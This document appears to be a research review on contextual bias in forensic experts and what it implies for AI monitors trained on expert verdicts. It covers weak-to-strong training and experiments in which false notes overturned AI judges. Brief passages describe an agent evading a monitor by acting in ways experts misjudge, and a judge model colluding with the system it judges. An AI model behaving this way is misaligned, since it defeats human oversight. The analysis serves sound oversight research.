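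*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) summarises the result as examiners changing 17% of their judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. All four of these changes followed hints that the suspect was innocent. Three identifications became exclusions and one became "cannot decide". The only change from exclusion to identification came in a trial with no hint. Two other examiners had confirmed that the original conclusions were right, so the hints led to three false exclusions and no false identifications. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that hints of guilt cause false identifications, although it is often cited as a warning about wrongful convictions.

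Irrelevant information seems to have more influence when the judgment is difficult. Three of the four changes that followed hints were on pairs that independent examiners had rated as difficult. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar findings that context had more influence when bitemarks were distorted or incomplete and when polygraph charts were inconclusive.

### A DNA mixture

A sample that mixes several people's DNA can be hard to interpret, despite DNA analysis's reputation for objectivity. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) uses a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and the law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The laboratory's analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of these men as a contributor to the mixture, and this conclusion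 provided the required evidence.

Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at one accredited government laboratory, along with the technical details but not the story of the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts that he could not be excluded.

This is good evidence that analysts disagree about such mixtures even when they follow the same guidelines, but weaker evidence of bias. Dror and Hampikian compared the 17 analysts with the original casework, rather than telling the story to a random half of them. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without hearing the story, so the original analysts might have done so too. The original analysts may also have differed from the 17 in training or in the guidelines they followed. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context "may have" biased the interpretation.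 Later papers are less careful. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, describe the study as though it had shown that knowing about the plea bargain changed analysts' opinions.

### Searching a hard drive

A digital forensic examiner searches a computer's records for traces of what someone did, which is close to what an AI monitor does with an agent's logs. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same hard drive to analyse. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that some received only basic information about the case. Others heard that the suspect had confessed, that she had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed her. The examiners who had reason to think she was innocent found the least incriminating evidence, and those who heard about a motive found the most.

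The evidence on the drive was the same for everyone, so the information affected what examiners noticed as well as how they judged it. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* likewise reports that context biased their observations. This kind of error is hard for a colleague to catch. Someone checking a fingerprint comparison can look at the same two prints, but someone checking a report on a hard drive sees only the files the first examiner found, unless they repeat the search. Similarly, a person who reviews a monitor's alarms never sees the sessions it cleared.

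The groups were small, since only 53 examiners were divided among at least four groups. The examiners who heard about a motive found the most, even though a confession seems more incriminating, so the results don't quite fit a simple pattern in which more incriminating information makes people find more. Even examiners with the same information often disagreed. The Justice Gap quotes Sunde and Dror's warning that low consistency shows "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance". For a developer who wants to train a monitor on examiners' work, this inconsistency may be as big a problem as the bias.

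### How much the experiments establish

The best-known experiments are small, but there are many others. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to fingerprint work. But the number of studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and pooling small studies doesn't remove flaws that they share.

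Many of these experiments are limited because they measure whether conclusions change, not whether they become less accurate. If one examiner says "match" and another says "no match" about the same evidence, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one, and information about the case could sometimes correct a mistake. Stewart and Kukucka argue that at least one examiner must be wrong whenever examiners disagree about the same evidence, but that isn't true when one of the answers is "inconclusive".

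Results can also depend on what the researchers measure. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a criminal with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the criminal, and the program's confidence scores (98, 90 and 84) were assigned to the faces at random. People rated the face with the highest score most similar to the criminal, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. Yet the scores had no detectable effect on which face people picked, as those who chose one picked the high-, middle- and low-scoring faces about equally often.

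The results were almost the reverse in a second task, which used random biographical details instead of scores. Participants most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, but the overall effect of the details on similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a later attention check, so many may not have read the details closely.

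Fingerprint research has also produced null results. Schiffer and Champod found in 2007 that neither information about the case nor the presence of a comparison print changed how many features people noted when they first analysed a latent print. In a later experiment by Schiffer with students, the two together influenced the evaluation that followed, though more for some prints than for others. So context may affect one step of a workflow and not another, and a single figure for "the effect of bias" would not show that difference.

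Experts are not good at judging their own susceptibility to bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017). Most believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower, and many recognised bias in other examiners but not in themselves. Dror argues that willpower doesn't work, and that experience can make bias worse because experienced people rely more on what they expect to see. The experiments above support only the weaker claim that experience doesn't reliably prevent bias, because they don't compare experts with novices closely enough to show that experience increases it.

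These findings give a developer reason to suspect that some expert verdicts in a training set reflect information that wasn't in the evidence, but they don't provide a rate the developer could use to correct those verdicts. Researchers have also tested directly whether AI judges respond to irrelevant information in the same way.

### Can irrelevant information make experts more accurate?

Some researchers argue that examiners should be allowed to use information about the case. Thompson quotes a review by Curley and colleagues, which said that task-irrelevant information "may even promote accurate decision-making". The argument is that most people who confess are guilty, so an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing about a confession will usually be leaning towards the correct conclusion.

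A later experiment by Curley and colleagues illustrates this. They showed 195 members of the public short videos that resembled security footage and asked whether a particular face was the one in the video. Some videos came with a statement that the face matched. When it did match, people who saw the statement were faster and more confident, and they were also more accurate because the statement was true.

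Thompson accepts that context can help an examiner reach the correct conclusion more often, but he objects that it can also make the examiner's evidence less useful. To show how, he fitted a model to the results of the 2011 fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues. In the model, each comparison gives the examiner an impression of similarity. For pairs from different fingers, similarity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For pairs from the same finger, the average is 3.52 and the spread is somewhat wider. Examiners report an identification if the similarity is above 2.97, an exclusion if it is below 1.21, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

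With these thresholds, an identification is about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Suppose an examiner hears about a confession and lowers the threshold for an identification to 2. The examiner now identifies more of the true matches (88%), but the false positive rate rises from roughly 0.15% to 2.2%, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 500 to about 39. The examiner still reports an "identification", and readers can't tell from the report that it is now much weaker evidence that the prints match.

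The court may then count the confession twice. In the invented example above, the confession multiplied the odds by 16 and the prints multiplied them by 20, giving odds of 80 to 1. If the examiner lets the confession strengthen the reported print evidence by the same factor of 16, jurors who also count the confession themselves will reach 1,280 to 1.

Thompson also modelled a simple legal system in which an eyewitness and a fingerprint examiner jointly determine the verdict. Lowering the examiner's identification threshold from 3 to 2 and exclusion threshold from 1.25 to 0.25 raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62% to 74%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%. He scored the outcomes, treating a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. High thresholds scored best when 10% of suspects were guilty, but low thresholds scored best when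 90% were, because they led to so many more correct convictions.

The defenders of context are therefore right under some conditions, at least if the aim is to maximise this score. Thompson replies that examiners are badly placed to recognise those conditions, because they hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and because weighing the whole case isn't their job. Lower thresholds also put each innocent suspect at greater risk, even when they improve the total. He says examiners who do adjust their thresholds from case to case should at least disclose it.

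I think this answer is persuasive for courts, but it depends on someone else combining the evidence.

A monitor that only raises alarms for a human reviewer is in a similar position to the examiner, since the reviewer may already know the agent's history and will count it a second time if the monitor has already used it. A monitor that can stop an agent on its own has to weigh all the evidence itself, and ignoring the base rate would make its decisions worse. The developer of such a monitor should set its threshold openly and measure the resulting error rates, rather than let the threshold change with what the monitor reads.

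Thompson assumes in the model that context changes the threshold but not the impression of similarity. In Stewart and Kukucka's study, however, confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked without changing which ones people picked. This matters for one proposed remedy, having examiners report a likelihood ratio instead of a conclusion. This removes the threshold, but Thompson acknowledges that context might still inflate the ratio.

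### Controlling what the examiner sees, and when

The simplest protection is blinding, or keeping irrelevant information from the person who judges. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of research on forensic evidence, notes that some laboratories already restrict examiners to task-relevant information.

Blinding can't remove all bias, because examiners need some of the information that biases them. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point. But an examiner who sees it first may find its features in the smudged print from the crime scene because they are looking for them. Dror describes the same danger with DNA, where knowing the suspect's profile can affect how an analyst reads a mixture.

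Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which examiners see information. Examiners first study only the evidence from the crime scene and write down its distinctive features. They then see the suspect's reference material and must document any change to their original analysis. Curley and colleagues add that a laboratory can also order the remaining task-relevant information by how objective and relevant it is. Slides from Wright State Alumni trace the approach to a 2008 proposal for DNA analysis and a broader 2015 version. They describe having analysts write down their conclusions before looking at references as "a controversial idea".

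The procedure should prevent examiners from quietly revising what they saw to fit the suspect. It also records every revision, so a laboratory can count how often conclusions change after examiners see the reference, and in which direction. However, Schiffer's results suggest that context may mainly affect the final evaluation. If so, having examiners write down their initial observations first won't help much unless the laboratory also withholds the confession. Unmasking also doesn't make examiners consistent, since Dror and Charlton's examiners sometimes changed their minds even when given no hint.

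The irrelevant information can be the order in which experts see the evidence. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list of closest candidates that software had found in a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have suggested removing the software's scores and shuffling the candidates before anyone compares them. A developer could do the same with a queue of agent sessions that another program has ranked by risk.

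A developer who copies a forensic workflow therefore needs to know what the experts saw and in what order, because a training set that contains only the evidence and the verdict may leave out the confession that led to the verdict.

### People who check an AI's answers

For people who oversee AI, the most tempting extra information is often the AI's own answer. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on people who knew that an AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The participants were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that most people could not answer without help.

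In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, discussing each question with GPT-3.5 and then answering it again. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so participants would have done slightly better, at 75%, by copying those answers.

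Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. That is encouraging, since oversight is meant to catch the model's errors, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer. The list didn't help, since people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it were right 74% of the time.

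After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have found support for some of the claims in the argument and taken that as support for its conclusion. This seems plausible, but the main experiment had no randomly assigned group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer. People may instead have been misled by some of the web pages they found.

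A separate group of ten people did research without seeing any AI answer. Their accuracy averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the same answer may have brought both strong and weak judges closer to the AI's own accuracy.

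By Thompson's test, an answer that is right 75% of the time has some value as information, and an overseer who only wants to be right may reasonably defer to it. But this becomes a problem when someone else treats the overseer's approval as an independent check. If the overseer mostly repeats the AI's answer, the approval adds little evidence, just as a fingerprint match adds little if it rests on the confession.

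Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The reanalysis suggests that many participants succeeded by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy will stop working as models become able to answer nearly every question their overseers can.

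The researchers also tested their suggestion of training models on the habits of the best overseers. In the first study, they showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. They had offered a bonus to anyone whose strategy raised the model's accuracy from 75% to at least 85%, and nobody earned it. The best strategy reached 84.9%, but the researchers think its long conversations helped mainly by giving the model more room to reconsider its answers.

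The second study trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top performers had researched their answers. The trained model then wrote similar records for new questions, and GPT-4o used them to choose its answers. This worked no better than asking GPT-4o directly. The test was small and used a model from 2024. The trained model also imitated the form of the research records without searching the web, so it had no new evidence to work with.

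## Which expert errors does a model trained on experts keep?

If a monitor copies an expert and gets a case wrong, either the expert would have got it wrong too, or the expert would have been right and the monitor gave a different answer. The monitor's error rate therefore can't exceed the expert's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If experts are wrong on 10% of cases and the monitor disagrees with them on 5%, the monitor is wrong on at most 15%.

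### What the bound leaves open

A monitor may do much better than this bound, because some of its departures correct the expert's mistakes. Let *a* be the expert's error rate, *d* the share of cases on which the monitor departs from the expert, and *c* the share on which the expert is wrong and the monitor departs. If "alarm" and "clear" are the only possible verdicts, a monitor that departs from a wrong expert must be right. The monitor then repeats *a* − *c* of the expert's errors and adds *d* − *c* of its own, so its error rate is

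*m* = (*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *c*) = *a* + *d* − 2*c*

If experts are wrong in 10% of cases and the monitor departs from their judgments in 5%, the monitor's error rate is 15% if every departure introduces a mistake and 5% if every departure corrects one.

A developer who only compares the monitor with experts learns how often the two disagree (*d*), but not how often either is wrong. The security model that Khanna and colleagues trained gave a different label from the analysts on 17.4% of test cases. If the analysts were wrong on 5% of those cases, the model was wrong on between 12.4% and 22.4%. If the analysts were wrong on 15%, the model was wrong on between 2.4% and 32.4%.

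A low overall departure rate can also hide a large false negative rate. Suppose something is wrong in 1% of sessions and the monitor departs from the experts on 0.5% of all sessions. If those departures are all bad sessions that the experts would have caught and the monitor clears, the monitor's false negative rate is 50 percentage points higher than the experts'. So a developer needs to apply the bound separately to bad cases and harmless cases.

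UK AISI's plan for making AI systems honest through debate relies on the same two quantities. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who is right. Human judges are too slow for training, so a model simulates them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a system. The requirements include a bound on how far human judgments are systematically wrong and another on how far the simulation systematically differs from the humans. Neither bound covers random errors, which "should wash out over the course of training".

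Buhl and colleagues expect the human part to be among the hardest. A developer could compare human judgments with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes in fields where nobody can check the answer. The developer could also look for known biases, but this would miss undiscovered ones. Their main worry about the simulation is that the model playing the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps by colluding with the system it is judging.

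Both bounds also depend on which cases a developer counts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers the assumption that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. This could hold for the questions people normally receive but fail in a debate, since debaters might steer towards questions people get wrong. An AI agent trying to evade a monitor could similarly act mostly in ways that experts misjudge. An error rate measured on ordinary sessions would then be far too low.

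A reader of the post asked how anyone could check the fraction without ground truth. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers. Comparing against those answers would expose errors people make because they are rushed or inexperienced, but not errors the whole profession makes.

### Replacing one judge with a formula

Psychologists have studied copies of human judges since long before language models existed. They ask someone to judge many cases, for example by estimating how likely each of a hundred patients is to become violent, and record the cues available in each case. They fit a formula that predicts the person's judgments from the cues, and test whether the formula predicts the real outcomes better than the person did. This method is usually called judgmental bootstrapping.

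The lens model equation shows when it works. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as

*r*ₐ = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the terms are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They come from two linear formulas that use the same cues, one fitted to the judge's answers and one fitted to the real outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth collected values from 259 tasks in 78 papers:

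| Term | What it measures | Average | In a formula that copies the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | How well the judge predicts the outcome | 0.55 | Replaced by *G R*ₑ |
| *G* | How well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the correct weighting | 0.81 | Unchanged |
| *R*ₑ | How well the best formula predicts the outcome | 0.79 | Unchanged |
| *R*ₛ | How consistently the judge follows a formula | 0.80 | Becomes 1 |
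| *C* | What the judge knows that neither formula captures | 0.05 | Lost |

A formula that copies the judge applies the same weights every time, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears. Its accuracy is *G R*ₑ. It beats the judge when

*G R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by being inconsistent, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from knowledge outside the formula. With the average values in the table, the left side is about 0.13 and the right side about 0.02. *C* would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.35 before the judge did better than the formula.

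So copying a judge removes random error and keeps systematic error. If a judge gives too much weight to a useless cue, *G* is below 1, and the copy has the same *G*. Copying also loses any expertise the judge drew from cues that weren't recorded.

Across the 259 tasks, the copies' accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. But Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the equation, and they note that a proper test would try each formula on new cases. Also, most of the tasks were laboratory exercises.

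Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, studied only tasks that resembled real decisions and in which judges got no feedback. Across 52 such tasks, models that copied the judges were more accurate than the judges by 0.07 on average. They report that the model did better in 42 tasks, but the gains they list, rounded to two decimal places, are positive in 35, zero in six and negative in eleven. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts. The uncertainty range for experts is −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may have no advantage over them. In one of the tasks where the model did worse, which is similar to a monitor's task, six experienced polygraph interpreters judged from charts whether people were lying about a theft, and copying them lowered accuracy by 0.06.

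Karelaia and Hogarth found that, after allowing for differences between tasks, experts followed their own rules more consistently than novices did. This leaves less random error to remove, which fits the small gain for experts. Experts' cue weights were no closer to the correct ones than novices' were. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving a list. Someone investigating an agent's logs also has to find the cues, so these averages probably overstate how much a simple formula would help there.

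Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying a judge improves predictions slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can do it "blindly" when they have no outcomes to check against. A developer who doesn't know the experts' error rate is in that situation. But the copy's error rate is also unknown, and it could be high despite the slight improvement. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes one of the oldest examples, a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to a typical expert matched their predictions closely. But the formula's predictions had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

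Psychiatrists made a similar mistake in another study that Armstrong cites. Fifteen of them predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with how suspicious a patient seemed (0.49), but actual assaults hardly did (−0.03). Researchers could detect the mistake only because they had a record of the assaults.

Copying can make judgments worse. If a judge reads the cues backwards, *G* is negative, and a model that follows the judge's rule more consistently than the judge does will get more answers wrong. Armstrong's example is academic reviewers, who tend to reject surprising findings. An author with such a finding is better off with inconsistent reviewers, since one of them may accept the paper by accident.

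Removing inconsistency may not help much when people know little to begin with. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States to guess the average high temperature in each month for cities around the world. People working alone were off by 16.1°F on average. Replacing each person's twelve guesses with a smooth curve fitted to them reduced the error by 0.75°F, while letting people consult the temperatures of an American city of their choice reduced it by 3.4°F. The participants were not experts, but the comparison is useful because it shows a limit of smoothing, which removes erratic guesses but can't help someone who doesn't know that January is summer in Sydney.

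A linear formula uses a short list of cues, but a modern language model can read the whole log. The language model should therefore lose less of what experts know, but it can also learn more of their bad habits.

### Learning from many experts

A model can also outperform its sources by learning from many of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains this through temperature, a setting that controls how a language model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each output with the probability it learned in training. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one.

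Suppose that many experts judge the same kinds of cases and a model learns exactly how often they give each answer. At a temperature of 1, it answers like an expert drawn at random, so its average performance equals the experts' average. At a temperature near 0, it gives the answer the experts give most often. This is in effect a vote among the experts, which can be more accurate than any one of them.

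Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models on online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the model avoided a blunder. This fits the voting explanation, since weak players blunder in different ways.

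The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think its training games had too little variety. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players share gaps in their understanding, so their mistakes aren't just random departures from how a 2000-rated player would play. They did find less variety in the moves of the 1500 group, although they could measure it only in positions that came up often. A simpler possibility is that none of the models could have played much above 1500 whatever the training data, because they were small and saw only a list of moves, never the board. Three models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

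Voting reduces only the errors that experts don't share. Suppose that every expert is wrong on the same 10% of cases, and that on the remaining 90% each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A single expert is wrong on 10% + 90% × 20% = 28% of cases. If a panel of five decides by majority vote, it is wrong on the remaining cases when at least three experts err, which happens 5.8% of the time. The panel's error rate is therefore 10% + 90% × 5.8%, or about 15%.

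| Experts in the panel | Cases the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% |
| 3 | 19.4% |
| 5 | 15.2% |
| 9 | 11.8% |
| 25 | 10.03% |

No panel has an error rate below 10%. A model that learned from thousands of such experts and always gave the most common answer would also be wrong on 10% of cases. It would disagree with any one expert on 18% of cases, and adding that to the expert's 28% error rate gives a simple upper bound of 46% on the model's error rate. The bound is this loose because the model is right and the expert is wrong whenever they disagree.

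The experts' disagreements wouldn't reveal the 10% of cases that they all get wrong. Any two of these experts agree on about 71% of cases. If they were all right on that 10%, they would still agree on about 71%, but a large panel would then almost never be wrong.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts about an invented world right, and trained a model on what the experts wrote. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were independent and scattered among many possible wrong answers, which left the correct answer the most common. A monitor that can only output "alarm" or "clear" doesn't have this advantage, since experts who get a case wrong all give the same wrong verdict. If most experts are wrong, that verdict is the most common.

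Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions about fields outside their own, so errors are rarely uncorrelated. A model may still do well if people mostly write about what they know, because specialists then supply most of the examples on each topic. A developer collecting verdicts could arrange this by sending each case to a specialist in that kind of case.

Running several copies of a monitor is a poor substitute for several experts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Five copies of one monitor may agree because they share a flaw. People's errors can also become correlated if they all see the same AI-written draft before they judge, as the freelancers did in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues.

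### Which forensic errors would survive?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes human labelling errors that come from ambiguous items, from lasting tendencies of particular annotators, and from changes within one person from one occasion to the next. The forensic studies contain examples of all of these, and a model trained on experts would treat them differently.

False fingerprint identifications look mostly random, since examiners in the black-box studies didn't make the same ones as each other or repeat their own. A model trained on many examiners and run at low temperature should avoid most of them. An exception may be prints like the ones from treated metal that led to most of the 2011 errors. If examiners saw more of these prints, they might make the same errors as each other.

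Examiners share some of their false exclusions. The 2011 rates were 5.3% for one examiner and 0.85% for two examiners excluding the same pair. These rates fit the model in the worked example if all examiners wrongly exclude the same 0.6% of matching pairs and each errs independently on about 4.7% of the rest. In that case, a copy of a large panel could cut false exclusions from 5.3% to about 0.6%. This is a rough estimate, because real pairs vary gradually in difficulty instead of falling into two groups.

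Majority voting makes errors more likely on the hardest pairs. On the distorted pair that 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded, an examiner chosen at random has about a 17% chance of avoiding the error. A majority vote of five examiners has about a 4% chance, and a model that always gives the most common answer has almost no chance.

Some errors come mostly from a few people. In the FBI/Ames study, a few firearms examiners made nearly half of the hard errors. A monitor trained on all the examiners in the study would mostly not copy those errors, because the other examiners' judgments would outweigh them. This can happen even when an examiner makes the same error systematically.

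The same process can exaggerate experts' caution. Firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" on most comparisons between bullets from different guns. If they did so equally often for every such pair, a model that always gave the most common answer would never rule out a gun. Some pairs are easier than others, so the effect would be less extreme. A developer could avoid it by having the model predict the share of experts who would give each verdict and then setting a threshold, for example raising an alarm if the model predicts that even a fifth of experts would object. This would still miss any problem that no expert would notice.

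Contextual bias is harder to classify. Suppose some of the experts who labelled a training set knew about suspects' confessions. If the confessions are unrelated to anything the model can see, their effect on the labels looks like noise, and much of it may average out. But if confessions are more common in certain kinds of cases, the model can learn a bias towards guilt in those cases. The same could happen with a monitor if reviewers know that one agent has misbehaved before. If the logs show which agent is acting, a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts may learn to rate that agent's actions as more suspicious, whatever it does.

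### Strong models with weaker teachers

The models in these examples learn everything they know from the experts. A developer today would start with a language model that already knows a great deal and might recognise some of the experts' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) was an early test of this idea. Researchers trained a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level one recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

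The strong student models also learned some of their weak supervisors' mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors on more cases than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating its errors on at least 10% of cases. Students agreed with their supervisors less when the gap in ability was larger. They also copied fewer mistakes when they were rewarded for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor.

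Theorists have since worked out more precisely which errors a student keeps. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study models whose output depends linearly on their training labels, and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student learns the first part in full and filters out the second. In the simplest case,

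supervisor's error = learnable part + unlearnable part

student's error = learnable part + *A*

where *A* is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor whenever the unlearnable part is larger than *A*. Here "unlearnable" describes a pattern that the student can't express in terms of the features it uses. An expert's erratic slips are likely to be of that kind, whereas a simple rule such as "long ears of corn are good" is easy to learn.

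Two groups of experts with the same error rate can therefore train models with very different error rates. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer who picked the most accurate experts might not get the most accurate model. A larger model usually has a smaller *A*, but it can also represent more of the experts' errors, so it isn't automatically safer.

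Other recent theoretical results are similar, but they differ widely in how much the student gains. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student inherits its teacher's error one-to-one in whatever it has learned, and that the teacher's blind spots limit the student's performance. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe a much more favourable case: the student's error scales with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. This holds only for a simple two-layer network and a particular kind of target, and under other conditions in the paper the student gains less or nothing. None of these results covers the usual way of training large language models, so they are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for making numerical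 estimates.

In experiments on language models, the pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama models shown many labelled examples in a prompt did better with labels that a model had generated than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Random errors average out over a large training set, but a prompt may hold too few examples for that to happen.

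A model can also pick up a bias it didn't have before. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, fine-tuned a Llama model on political articles that each had a progressive or conservative slant. The model was even-handed on 82% of test questions before this training and on about 50% afterwards. The opposite slants did not cancel out, perhaps because a model that imitates a mixture of slanted writers still gives each article it writes a slant.

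Harris and colleagues then trained the model on the same articles with a label stating the slant of each. When they asked this version for unbiased writing, it was even-handed on 65% of questions, so the labels prevented almost half of the damage. Randomly shuffled labels made no difference. The experiment was small, and the AI model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training articles. Even so, a developer could try something similar with experts' verdicts, by recording what each expert had been told about the case and including that in the training data. The developer could then ask the monitor for the verdict of an expert who had heard nothing irrelevant. This can work only for influences that someone thought to record.

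Better training methods have not removed the need for correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent gap between students trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct answers, and warns that confidently wrong labels can do serious damage when new cases differ from the training cases. Li and Cai prove that more unlabelled data can't always solve the problem. They construct two situations, one where learning from a given supervisor helps and one where it hurts. Without the correct answers, the two look identical, so no method of telling them apart is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

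They also show that a developer may not need many correct answers. In their setting, the number needed to decide how much weight to give each expert depends mainly on how many experts there are and how noisy the answers are, not on the size of the model. With five experts, the developer has at most four unknowns to estimate.

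## Do AI judges show the same contextual bias, and does blinding them work?

A monitor trained on experts' verdicts may learn biases caused by irrelevant information the experts had heard. It can also read such information while judging a case, and a copied workflow makes this likely. In a human team, the first person to look at a case often writes a triage note, which the next reviewer receives along with any earlier verdict and the history of the user or machine involved. Sharing this material saves time, and a developer who copies the team's steps will probably give it to the monitor too.

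Deleting a triage note from the monitor's input stops the note from influencing the verdict, but doesn't remove bias the model learned in training. The experiments below all gave general-purpose language models extra information when asking for a verdict. None of them trained a judge on verdicts from experts who had been told something irrelevant, so they can't show how much of the experts' bias a model trained that way would keep.

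### A false note from an expert

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another AI system's work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges the full log of an agent's work on a task, along with tools to check that work by running code, querying databases and inspecting the files the agent left behind. The tasks came from five datasets covering fixing bugs in real software, working at a command line, rearranging files, changing databases, and answering research questions using the web.

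Four judges each assessed about 980 cases three times, and the researchers took each judge's majority verdict on each case. The judge then assessed every case three more times with an added note that contradicted its verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the note said that all requirements were met. Automatic checks, such as hidden software tests, supplied the ground truth.

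| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) |

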